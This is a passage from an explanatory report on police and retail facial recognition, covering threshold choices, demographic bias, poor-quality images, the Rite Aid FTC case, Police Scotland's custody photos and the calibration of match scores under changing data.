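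The inspectors' findings in November 2026 undercut the Home Office's reliance on human review. According to CaraComp's summary, officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

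The missing records matter most for judging the safeguard, because without them no one can work out how often reviewers accept wrong candidates, or whether they do so more often for some groups. The retained photos affect people more directly, by exposing those who should not be in the gallery to false matches. CaraComp's account includes no estimate of how many people police wrongly investigated, which is what ministers had wanted to know.

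### What the regulators knew

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research.

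Because of the delay, outsiders could not question police chiefs' figures or ask for the missing count of identifications when the chiefs weighed the bias against lost leads in the autumn of 2024. Since then, the regulator has audited five forces' use of face recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The regulator's advice includes checking that systems are accurate and taking steps to reduce bias.

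The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, sets out government plans for a law on police use of face recognition and for a new independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require police to publish their thresholds and the evidence for any change, but the proposals so far are high-level.

### The Idemia replacement

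The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, from the French company Idemia, for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new software did much better than Cognitec's on the same searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3981, and the highest for a false candidate was 3051. At any threshold between the two, such as 3500, the software found every person who was in the gallery and returned no candidates for those who were not, so the results were the same for all groups.

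A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's own *Summary* is more accurate, because it attributes the even results to certain settings of the algorithm. Outside that range, the groups diverge again:

| Idemia threshold | Measure | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
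| 2010 | FPIR | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 2212 | FPIR | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3500 | FPIR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3500 | Hit rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7727 | Hit rate | 95.0% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| 8640 | Hit rate | 90.0% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 87.4% | 92.0% |

NPL found no statistically significant ethnic difference in Idemia's false positives at thresholds of 2010 or 2212, though the difference between age groups was significant at 2010. Idemia's gaps were also far smaller than Cognitec's. Its false positive rate for Black women was between three and four times its rate for white women (at an overall FPIR of 2 percent), while Cognitec's rate for Black women was about a hundred times its rate for white women (at an overall FPIR of 2.7 percent). At 7727, a threshold much stricter than photos like these require, Idemia's software missed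 significantly more Black women than Black men.

Idemia's advantage may well survive the move to a larger gallery. In NPL's test, cutting the FPIR from 10 to 1 percent required raising the threshold from 1860 to 2343, about 480 points for a tenfold reduction. If that pattern continues, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR of roughly 0.4 percent in a gallery of 19 million, provided the probes are as good as NPL's. This extrapolates well beyond the measured range, but it leaves a far larger margin for error than Cognitec's results do.

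Poor-quality probe images are a greater danger. The gap between 3051 and 3981 applies only to the photographs that NPL used, and blurred stills could push many true matches below 3500. Police would then have to choose, as in 2024, between losing identifications and lowering the threshold until false candidates return and fall unevenly on different groups. A test on real CCTV stills before the service chooses a threshold, with hit rates and FPIRs for each group, would show how wide the gap is for those images.

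The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that it has replaced Cognitec's software in the national database.

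## Blurred and low-resolution images

The CCTV images police search with are usually worse than the photographs in the NIST and NPL tests. The still images NPL searched with had about 200 pixels between the eyes, while researchers simulating surveillance footage use images with as few as five. Poor images change the scores, but whether they cause more false matches or more misses depends largely on whether the system applies a threshold.

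### How poor images move the scores

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) used portraits from MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-quality photos. Each person's newest photo was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. The researchers blurred the probes in five steps, and separately shrank them from 224 × 224 pixels to as small as 28 × 28. For each probe, they recorded the highest score with another photo of the same person and the highest with a photo of anyone else.

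Blur and low resolution lowered the scores for photos of the same person but barely changed the scores for photos of different people. This held for all three open-source models tested, even though two had been trained to take image quality into account. The reason is probably that blur removes details that make photos of the same person look alike, and photos of different people share few of those details to begin with.

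These searches had no threshold, so the software always returned the most similar face. Because everyone searched for was in the gallery, an error meant that another person's photo had scored higher than the right person's. With one of the models, ArcFace, this happened to more than 1 percent of women at the strongest blur and more than 10 percent at 28 × 28 pixels. Bhatta and colleagues call the increase a rise in the false positive identification rate (FPIR), but NIST uses that term only for searches for people who are not in the gallery.

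A threshold turns most of these errors into misses. Suppose a sharp photo of a man scores 0.80 against his mugshot and 0.35 against the most similar stranger's. Blur lowers the first score to 0.30 and leaves the second at 0.35. Software that always returns the top face now returns the stranger, while software with a threshold of 0.5 returns nobody.

| Person in the probe | Image | Always return the top face | Threshold set on good images |
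|---|---|---|---|
| In the gallery | Good | Right person | Right person |
| In the gallery | Poor | Sometimes a stranger | Often nobody |
| Not in the gallery | Good | A stranger | Almost always nobody |
| Not in the gallery | Poor | A stranger | Almost always nobody |

When images are poor, police who receive five faces for every search, as the Washington County sheriff's office did, risk investigating the wrong people. Setting a strict threshold can instead lose them leads, which may explain part of the fall in British police search results after chiefs raised the threshold.

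### A threshold fixed on good photographs

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues), published in July 2026, shows most clearly how many leads a fixed threshold can lose. The experiment again used MORPH portraits, this time only of Black men. It had 2,123 probes and nine galleries of 2,500 to 12,926 men, with one to four photos of each man. The researchers searched for each man both with and without his older photos in the gallery.

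Each probe came in four versions: the original, a moderately blurred copy, a copy reduced to 18 × 18 pixels (about six pixels between the eyes), and a copy reduced to 14 × 14 pixels (about five). With nine galleries, this made 36 combinations.

The researchers set one threshold, 0.495, using the original photos and a gallery with two photos per man. At that threshold, the software accepted 99.8 percent of searches for men in the gallery and 0.2 percent of searches for men who were not. They used the same threshold for all 36 combinations and compared it with two alternatives: a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error in each combination, and a rule based on agreement between ten models. The table shows the percentage of searches in which each rule accepted a match, for a gallery of 12,500 men with two photos each.

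| Probe image | Fixed threshold: enrolled | Fixed: not enrolled | Retuned threshold: enrolled | Retuned: not enrolled | Agreement: enrolled | Agreement: not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Blurred | 33.0 | 0 | 91.1 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| 18 × 18 | 33.0 | 0 | 89.5 | 10.6 | 84.3 | 3.5 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.9 | 0 | 64.1 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 1.6 |

On the 14 × 14 images, the fixed threshold accepted between 0.6 and 1.7 percent of the enrolled men, depending on the gallery, and almost none of the men who were not enrolled. A police force that ran 1,000 such searches for people in its database would find between 6 and 17 of them. If it monitored only false matches, it would see almost none and wrongly conclude that the threshold was working.

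The drop is also sudden. In this gallery, a third of enrolled men were accepted when their images had six pixels between the eyes, but less than 1 percent were accepted at five. A deployer whose cameras perform tolerably at one distance could lose nearly every match a little farther away.

The number of people in the gallery did not affect these hit rates, because a true match's score doesn't depend on who else is enrolled. With two photos per man, the fixed threshold accepted 0.9 percent of enrolled men whether the gallery held 2,500 people or 12,500. Using four photos per man gave the software more chances to find a close match, but raised the rate only to 1.7 percent.

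### Retuning the threshold

The best threshold fell from an average of 0.488 for the original photos to 0.316 for the 14 × 14 versions. Lowering the threshold recovered most of the enrolled men when the images were moderately poor. At 14 × 14, however, the scores for the same man and for different men overlapped so much that even at the best threshold, the software accepted a third of the men who were not enrolled. When it accepted an enrolled man, it named the right person only 66 to 84 percent of the time.

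Pangelinan and colleagues regard this retuning as a theoretical ceiling, because a deployer can't know in advance what images will arrive. That seems too pessimistic, since a deployer can measure each image when it arrives, and Bhatta and colleagues note that blur and face resolution are easy to estimate. In the 2026 results, the best threshold also varied more with image quality (by about 0.17 between the best and worst images) than with the gallery (by at most 0.064).

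A deployer could therefore set a separate threshold for each range of resolutions, or use likelihood ratios estimated from images of similar quality. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a score is if two images show the same person with how probable it is if they show different people. Either method would be harder to apply to real stills, which often combine blur with shadow and an awkward angle. Below some resolution, the deployer would do better to refuse the search.

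### Agreement between models

Pangelinan and colleagues propose a rule that uses agreement between models instead of the scores. Ten models each search the gallery and return the most similar person. If all ten return the same person, the system accepts that match. Otherwise, it reports that the person in the image is probably not enrolled. The reasoning is that someone in the gallery should rank first in every model, while someone who isn't will have a different lookalike in each.

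The rule's advantage on the worst images is easier to see in a realistic mix of searches. Suppose that a force runs 1,000 searches with 14 × 14 images, and that 300 of the people are in its database. At the rates in the table, the results would be:

| Rule | Matches naming the right person | Enrolled people given the wrong name | Matches for people not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 3 | 0 | 0 |
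| Retuned threshold | 127 to 161 | 31 to 65 | 242 |
| Agreement of ten models | 97 to 99 | 1 to 3 | 11 |

Nearly 90 percent of the agreement rule's matches would be right, compared with about a third of the retuned threshold's. The agreement rule's shorter list is much better for an investigator who may question anyone on it. But the two rules have almost the same overall accuracy on poor images, because the agreement rule also misses more enrolled people.

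On good photographs, requiring the models to agree works much worse than using a threshold. In searches for men who were not enrolled, all ten models returned the same wrong man 6.1 percent of the time, about thirty times the threshold's rate. The ten models were all versions of AdaFace with the same design and training images, and differed only in the random numbers from which training began. An officer might still regard their agreement as ten independent identifications, which would make these false matches unusually persuasive.

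The comparison also favors agreement because agreement uses ten models and the threshold uses only one. A threshold on the ten models' average score would have been a fairer comparison. The retuned threshold also balances the two kinds of error, whereas agreement strongly favors avoiding false matches. If scores are bell-shaped, extrapolating from two thresholds that the paper reports for the 14 × 14 images suggests that a threshold strict enough to match agreement's 1.6 percent of false matches would accept roughly a quarter of the enrolled men, while agreement accepted a third. Agreement still does better, but by less than the table suggests.

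The method does not entirely avoid choosing a cut-off, because someone must decide how many models to use and how many must agree. When only two models had to agree on the 14 × 14 images, the rule accepted 57 percent of the enrolled men and about 25 percent of the others. Going from two models to ten had much the same effect as raising a threshold.

The evidence for both rules comes only from mugshots of Black men, which the researchers degraded digitally, one defect at a time. It can't show whether 0.495 would have produced more false matches among women, as NIST's results for other software suggest it might. The largest gallery held about 52,000 photos, while the searchable part of Britain's national database is about 300 times as large. In a gallery of that size, ten similar models would have more chances to return the same lookalike.

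Another way to use rankings requires only one model. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) looks at where the other photos of the top-ranked person appear in the results. With mugshot-quality probes, when the second-ranked photo also showed that person, the person in the probe was enrolled about 85 percent of the time. The test used equal numbers of searches for enrolled and unenrolled people. If only one in ten searches were for an enrolled person, Bayes' rule would reduce the figure to about 39 percent. The method also needs at least two photos of each enrolled person.

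### Sunglasses and bad lighting

Some photographs that are hard to match would pass a check for blur. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an app to add dark glasses to 15,088 sharp portraits of white volunteers. The glasses reduced scores about as much as strong blur or shrinking the face to 37 × 37 pixels, although the pictures still looked good to a human viewer.

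Combined defects caused more errors than single ones. With sunglasses alone, the AdaFace model ranked a stranger first for 3 of 575 women, and with blur alone, for 1. With both, it did so for 26 women (4.5 percent) and 9 of 575 men. As in the 2023 blur study, everyone was in the gallery and the software applied no threshold. A system with a threshold would probably have returned no match for many of these people instead of a stranger.

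Digitally adding sunglasses to every gallery photo recovered 28 to 38 percent of the lost separation between right and wrong matches. Retraining a model with sunglasses in about 23 percent of its training images cut its rate of wrong top results for women by 43 percent, and the retrained model made no such errors for men.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) reports the most direct test of face recognition on police-quality images with a threshold applied. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra generated artificial faces and altered the contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution of the probes. They then searched a gallery of 167 faces with an ArcFace model, using the threshold its developers recommend. About half of the probes showed faces that were not in the gallery. They repeated the experiment 256 times with new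 samples.

False positives were most common near the original image quality and generally became rarer as the images got worse. Misses increased, especially with blur and low resolution. This pattern is expected when scores fall but the threshold stays fixed. Black women had the highest false positive rates under many conditions. As quality fell, the gaps between groups narrowed for false positives but widened for misses.

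Lighting was an exception, because low contrast and high brightness could produce many false positives. Grother's examples of very low-resolution faces that score highly against other people's faces are also exceptions. A deployer therefore can't assume that, with a threshold in place, every image defect will cause only a harmless missed match.

The experiment left out an important difficulty of real police work. The probe for an enrolled face was an edited copy of the gallery image, so it lacked the differences in age, expression and camera between a CCTV still and an old mugshot. Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that face recognition, even in the worst conditions, remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. The face recognition error rates they compare with those for fingerprints and firearms come from NIST tests on good photographs, so they only weakly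 support a claim about bad ones.

They also cite a police officer who pasted features from high-resolution images onto a suspect's poor photograph before searching with it. This may well raise the scores, but any resemblance is then partly to the faces the features came from.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

These experiments degraded only the probe. A poor photograph in a watchlist can do more harm, because the software compares it with every passer-by. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a watchlist in hundreds of American stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleges in a complaint (FTC, 2023) that Rite Aid enrolled tens of thousands of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest", often from CCTV stills and phone pictures, and sometimes from photographs of a video monitor.

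Rite Aid's policy required even lighting, a face turned to the camera and no glasses. Its first vendor warned that an enrollment without a good photo was not useful. But an employee told the vendor that most images from the chain's face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night. An executive also complained that a photo enrolled earlier the same day had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

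A single enrollment produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. An image from the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of those 1,000-plus alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. The image accounted for nearly 5 percent of the chain's alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000.

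Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid stores generated more than 5,000 alerts for people whom staff had enrolled over 100 miles away. The company could have avoided these by comparing customers only with people enrolled nearby, and it would probably have lost few true matches.

Poor images led to thousands of false alerts at Rite Aid but to misses in the experiments, possibly because the experiments fixed the threshold on good photographs. Rite Aid chose its threshold in consultation with its vendors, and the complaint gives neither the value nor the number of faces scanned. A threshold loose enough to match blurry enrollments would also match many strangers. Glare and overexposure, which the complaint lists among the images' faults, may also have raised strangers' scores.

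Staff generally didn't see the scores, so they couldn't distinguish an alert barely above the threshold from a strong one. They were usually told to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman after an alert for an enrollment they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff in another store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

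About 60 percent of the Rite Aid stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20 percent of all Rite Aid stores. The FTC says that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. Its complaint bases this on confidence scores, which were significantly more likely to be low for alerts in those stores and for alerts for women's names.

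Low scores are good evidence of more false alerts, though they don't show the cause. The software may have given strangers from these groups higher scores, as NIST has found with other products, or fewer of the enrolled people may have visited those stores. Rite Aid could have investigated by comparing alert outcomes across stores, but its staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

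The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor labeled its alerts "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. According to the complaint, Rite Aid never obtained accuracy test results from either company, so it had no measured error rate for the threshold used to decide whom staff confronted.

Rite Aid settled, but in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, it said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with these allegations and described the program as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC's proposed order would ban the company from using face recognition for security for five years and require it to delete the images and any models built from them. If Rite Aid later used another biometric security system, it would have to test its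 accuracy before deployment, notify people it enrolled or acted against, and shut the system down if errors put customers at risk.

### Police Scotland's custody photos

Poor gallery images can also exclude people from a search. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that a software fault had shrunk some of Police Scotland's custody photos below the recommended minimum file size. Further compression then made them unusable for face searches. The fault affected a sizable portion of the photos from 2019 to 2024.

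Someone whose only custody photo is among these is, in effect, missing from the gallery. A search for that person can return only wrong candidates or nobody, and the officer can't tell that the right photo exists but is unsearchable. The UK-wide Police National Database held over 19 million custody images at the time of the review, and the software could search about 16 million of them.

Police Scotland's face searches had a low match rate, 1.5 percent, but the data don't show whether bad images were the cause. The force would get that rate if 15 percent of the people it searched for had a searchable photo and the software found one in ten of them, which would suggest poor images. It would get the same rate if only 2 percent had such a photo and the software found three-quarters of them. Police Scotland kept no figures on false matches or misses and did not audit its face searches.

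The force told operators to disregard the similarity scores and use their own judgment, to avoid bias toward the software's results. This is reasonable if the scores mean little on such images. But the force had no standard procedure for comparing faces by eye, so two operators could reach different conclusions from the same list. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner also describes searches in which the software returned a young Black woman as a possible match for an older, bald white man. An operator can easily dismiss that result, but a real lookalike is much harder to reject when the probe image is blurred.

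The Commissioner recommended that Police Scotland improve its custody photos before joining the new national face-matching service. Better custody photos would help, but they wouldn't sharpen the CCTV stills that officers search with. To learn how much the stills contribute to the low match rate, the force could select CCTV images of people it has already identified by other means, confirm that their custody photos are searchable, then run the searches and count how many of those people the software finds.

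## Calibrated probabilities when the data change

In the blur experiments, the scores fell as the images got worse while the threshold stayed at 0.495. Probabilities would avoid this problem only if a 90 percent chance of being right meant the same thing for a sharp portrait and a CCTV still. A simple correction can turn a classifier's scores into accurate probabilities on the data used to fit the correction, but those probabilities are often wrong on other data.

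### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a number of any size, called a logit, for each category. It then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives confidences that add up to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before this step. If $z_k$ is the logit for category *k*, the new confidence in the top category is

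$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The categories keep their order, so the model's answers don't change.

Suppose a model looks at a picture and produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for toad. Raising *e* to each logit gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the confidence in "cat" is 54.6/64.7, or 84 percent. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 makes them 2, 1 and 0.5. Raising *e* to these gives about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6, and the confidence falls to 63 percent.

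To choose the temperature, the developer needs labeled pictures that the model did not train on. Suppose 100 such pictures all produce logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the model's first, second and third choices. The first choice is right for 63 pictures, the second for 23 and the third for 14. The penalty for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right category. The developer picks the temperature with the lowest average penalty.

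| Temperature | Confidence in the first choice | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.93 |

A temperature of 2 is best, and the stated confidence then matches the 63 percent of answers that are right.

This method worked well in Guo and colleagues' tests. For one network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the same network's ECE to 25.5 percent because it fitted the quirks of a small validation set.

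Guo and colleagues also explain why networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, saw this in a network they trained for 200 passes through the data. Its calibration error was lowest after about 60 passes and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. Their remedy penalizes the network for moving too far from its earlier, less confident predictions.

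Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. Suppose that 100 blurred pictures also produce logits of 4, 2 and 1, but the first choice is right for only 40 of them. The temperature is still 2, so the reported confidence is still 63 percent.

### Calibrated on clean images, tested on corrupted ones

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how badly this assumption can fail. They trained classifiers on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), and fitted the temperature on clean images. They then tested the classifiers on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained from different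 random starting points.

The table gives the ECE across the distorted test sets. A quarter of the sets had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

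Temperature scaling was better than no correction, but on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 percentage points or more on average. Ensembles were better calibrated but required running ten networks. But when the researchers randomly replaced some of the information in a set of online advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse than no correction, and ensembles did about as well as no correction.

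A confidence threshold can let through many more errors than expected when the data include unfamiliar classes. In one test, classifiers trained to recognize 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA were given sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were right. Someone who acted only on those answers would have expected at most one error in ten but got more than one in three. The classifiers had no category for unfamiliar bacteria, so every answer they gave about one was wrong.

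### What newer models have improved

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident on clean images, and their calibration improves when the images get worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer classifiers with three older ones on 97 altered versions of ImageNet. The newer models' confidence on clean images was lower than their accuracy. Corruption reduced accuracy more than confidence, so the gap narrowed and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell. The older models were already overconfident on clean images, and their ECE rose.

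Recalibrating on clean images removes this safety margin. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. A vendor that tunes its product for the best calibration on clean test data can therefore make its confidence scores less reliable on poor images.

The advantage also depends on the task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained both generations of models on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the pictures, every model's calibration error rose along with its number of wrong answers. The researchers attribute the earlier robustness to training on huge numbers of similar images rather than to the newer designs.

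Artificial corruption may not resemble the changes that deployers face. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore used real shifts, including new medical scanners, different laboratory stains and new locations. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a large pretrained model stayed better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging three models improved calibration further.

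Roschewitz and colleagues also found an easy way to improve the calibration of single models on shifted data. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This probably works because no answer about a texture is right, so the fitted confidence falls for every image. However, adding textures often worsened calibration on unshifted data and, in ensembles, on shifted data too. Methods designed for shifted data did no better than temperature scaling with the added textures.

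Results for satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models under simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the loss of calibration. Another method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The ensembles may have failed because the main part of each model stayed fixed, so their members probably shared many of the same errors.

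Lehmann and colleagues also tried selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the models answered for nearly every image.

### Correcting for a known shift

A deployer with old labeled data and new unlabeled data can sometimes recalibrate without labeling anything. It gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new data, then refits the mapping. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. A given input must have the same chance of each label as before, and the old data must include the kinds of input that now occur. If a police force has only sharp mugshots with known identities, reweighting them can't show how reliable the scores are on blurred stills.

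*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a method for training models to stay calibrated when the inputs change, provided the first condition holds. In a simulated test, the method reduced calibration error when the center of a cloud of 400 points moved but the rule for labeling them stayed the same. A deployer often can't tell whether its own shift is of this kind without new labels.

A change in the base rate is easier to correct. Suppose a certain score means a 90 percent chance of a match, or odds of 9 to 1, on a test set where half the pairs of photos show the same person. Without the score, the odds are even, so the score multiplies them by 9. In a deployment where only 1 pair in 100 matches, the odds start at 1 to 99. The same score raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent.

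The multiplier of 9 is the score's likelihood ratio. Forensic experts increasingly report likelihood ratios, which separate the strength of the face comparison from the other evidence in the case. But a likelihood ratio also comes from a set of test data, and it can be wrong for some of the people in that data.

### Right overall and wrong for each group

A vendor might convert the score for each of 1,000 pairs of photos, half from group A and half from group B, to a 90 percent probability of a match.

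| Group | Pairs | Same person | Different people | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| B | 500 | 410 | 90 | 82% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The stated 90 percent is exactly right overall, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for these pairs is zero. But 90 percent is too low for group A and too high for group B, which has nine times as many false matches as group A.

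The overall match rate also depends on the mix of groups. If nine-tenths of the vendor's pairs had come from group A, 96 percent would have matched, and the vendor would have converted the score to a probability of 96 percent. A deployer with nine-tenths of its pairs from group B would find that 84 percent matched. The vendor's probability would be 12 percentage points too high for that deployer, even though the match rate within each group had not changed.

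### One likelihood-ratio calibration for 18 groups

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) of the Netherlands Forensic Institute measured this kind of error under conditions like those in criminal cases. Few collections of CCTV images contain many people from each demographic group, so he used image generators to create 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, gender and age.

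Each synthetic person had passport photos and pictures in 13 everyday settings, such as a street or a shop. Geradts degraded the everyday pictures into CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera. This gave 689,484 pairs of images. When a pair showed two different people, they always had the same ancestry and gender, which makes the test harder.

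He ran a commercial system used in forensic work and seven open-source systems. For each system, he used pairs with known answers to convert similarity scores into likelihood ratios. He fitted one conversion for everyone and one for each ancestry group, and tested each conversion on people who weren't used to fit it. The difference between a pair's two likelihood ratios shows the error from treating all groups alike.

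On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. The order of the groups was largely the same across systems. The single calibration made the likelihood ratio about 2.1 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group and averaged over seven systems. The errors for the most overstated and most understated groups therefore differed by a factor of between five and six. For the commercial system, the factor was about 4.5 on video and 7.4 on CCTV stills.

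Errors of this size could matter in court. If the correct likelihood ratio is 1,000 and the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1,000, the probability that the suspect is the person in the image is 50 percent. With the average errors above, a court would arrive at about 68 percent for an Indonesian suspect and 28 percent for a Northern European one.

The groups hardly differed on passport photos, which seems to conflict with NIST's finding of large gaps even on good portraits. One reason may be that Geradts removed synthetic people whose passport photos looked too much like someone else's. With one generator, this filter removed 70 percent of the West African candidates and 26 percent of the Northern European ones. It took out many of the pairs most likely to produce false matches between passport photos, so the result is weak evidence that a single calibration is safe for good photographs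 of real people.

Differences in image quality did not explain the gap between groups on poor images. Geradts added the quality of both images to the calibration of one system and measured the result with a penalty for misleading likelihood ratios, which is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for uninformative evidence. On video, the penalty fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but the gap between groups stayed the same. A deployer that sets a separate threshold for each level of image quality may therefore recover many lost matches without treating groups more equally.

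An overall accuracy figure would not show the problem, because calibrating each group separately did not improve the overall penalty. Better software did not remove the problem either. The newest system had the best results on CCTV stills but the widest gap between groups on video, where the highest value was about 6.5 times the lowest.

The software's default settings can also hide the problem by excluding many of the images on which the groups differ most. By default, the commercial system found no face in 22 percent of the images, mostly CCTV stills and video with small faces. When Geradts lowered the minimum face size, the failure rate dropped to 3.3 percent.

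### Checks on real faces and a second generator

Image generators have their own biases, so Geradts repeated the test on two collections of real celebrity photos, BFW and RFW. The table shows the average error in the likelihood ratio for six open-source systems, relative to the average group.

| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.4 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
| Asian | 1.4 times too high | 1.3 times too low |
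| Black or African | no error | 1.3 times too high |
| White | 3.5 times too low | 1.3 times too low |

In both collections, a single calibration overstates the evidence for Indian faces and understates it for white faces. Geradts also reports overstated evidence for Black faces, but only RFW supports that, and the two collections disagree about Asian faces. The errors are smaller on RFW because its cleaner photos produce a wide gap between scores for the same person and scores for different people.

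Geradts tested the commercial system on 65,351 photos from a third collection, FairFace, rather than on BFW or RFW. FairFace doesn't record who is in each photo, so the test could only show false matches. Indian faces had 8.7 times the false match rate of white faces.

He also gave 1,008 of the same descriptions to a second image generator. The extreme groups were 5 to 9 times apart with the first generator, depending on the face recognition system, but only 2 to 3 times apart with the second. The first generator had made non-white faces too similar to one another, which by itself causes false matches. The second generator's smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because its ranking of the groups matched the ranking on real faces less well.

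On real faces, the extremes differed by a factor of 6 to 15 on BFW and about 2 on RFW. The fivefold figure is therefore plausible for poor images, but a court could not use it as a fixed correction to a likelihood ratio.

Geradts also tried a correction that needs no information about a person's group. It compares each probe image with 600 synthetic strangers and adjusts the probe's scores according to how high those comparisons score. A version that used only the 100 most similar strangers halved the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, on synthetic video. But on real surveillance images of 130 people, the same version gave 4 to 7 percent of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favors a match.

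Using all 600 strangers worked much better on those images. A calibration fitted only on synthetic CCTV stills then had a penalty of 0.020, almost as low as the 0.018 for one fitted on the real images. But most of the 130 people were Croatian, so the test could not show whether the correction treats groups equally.

### Why one increasing mapping leaves the disparities alone

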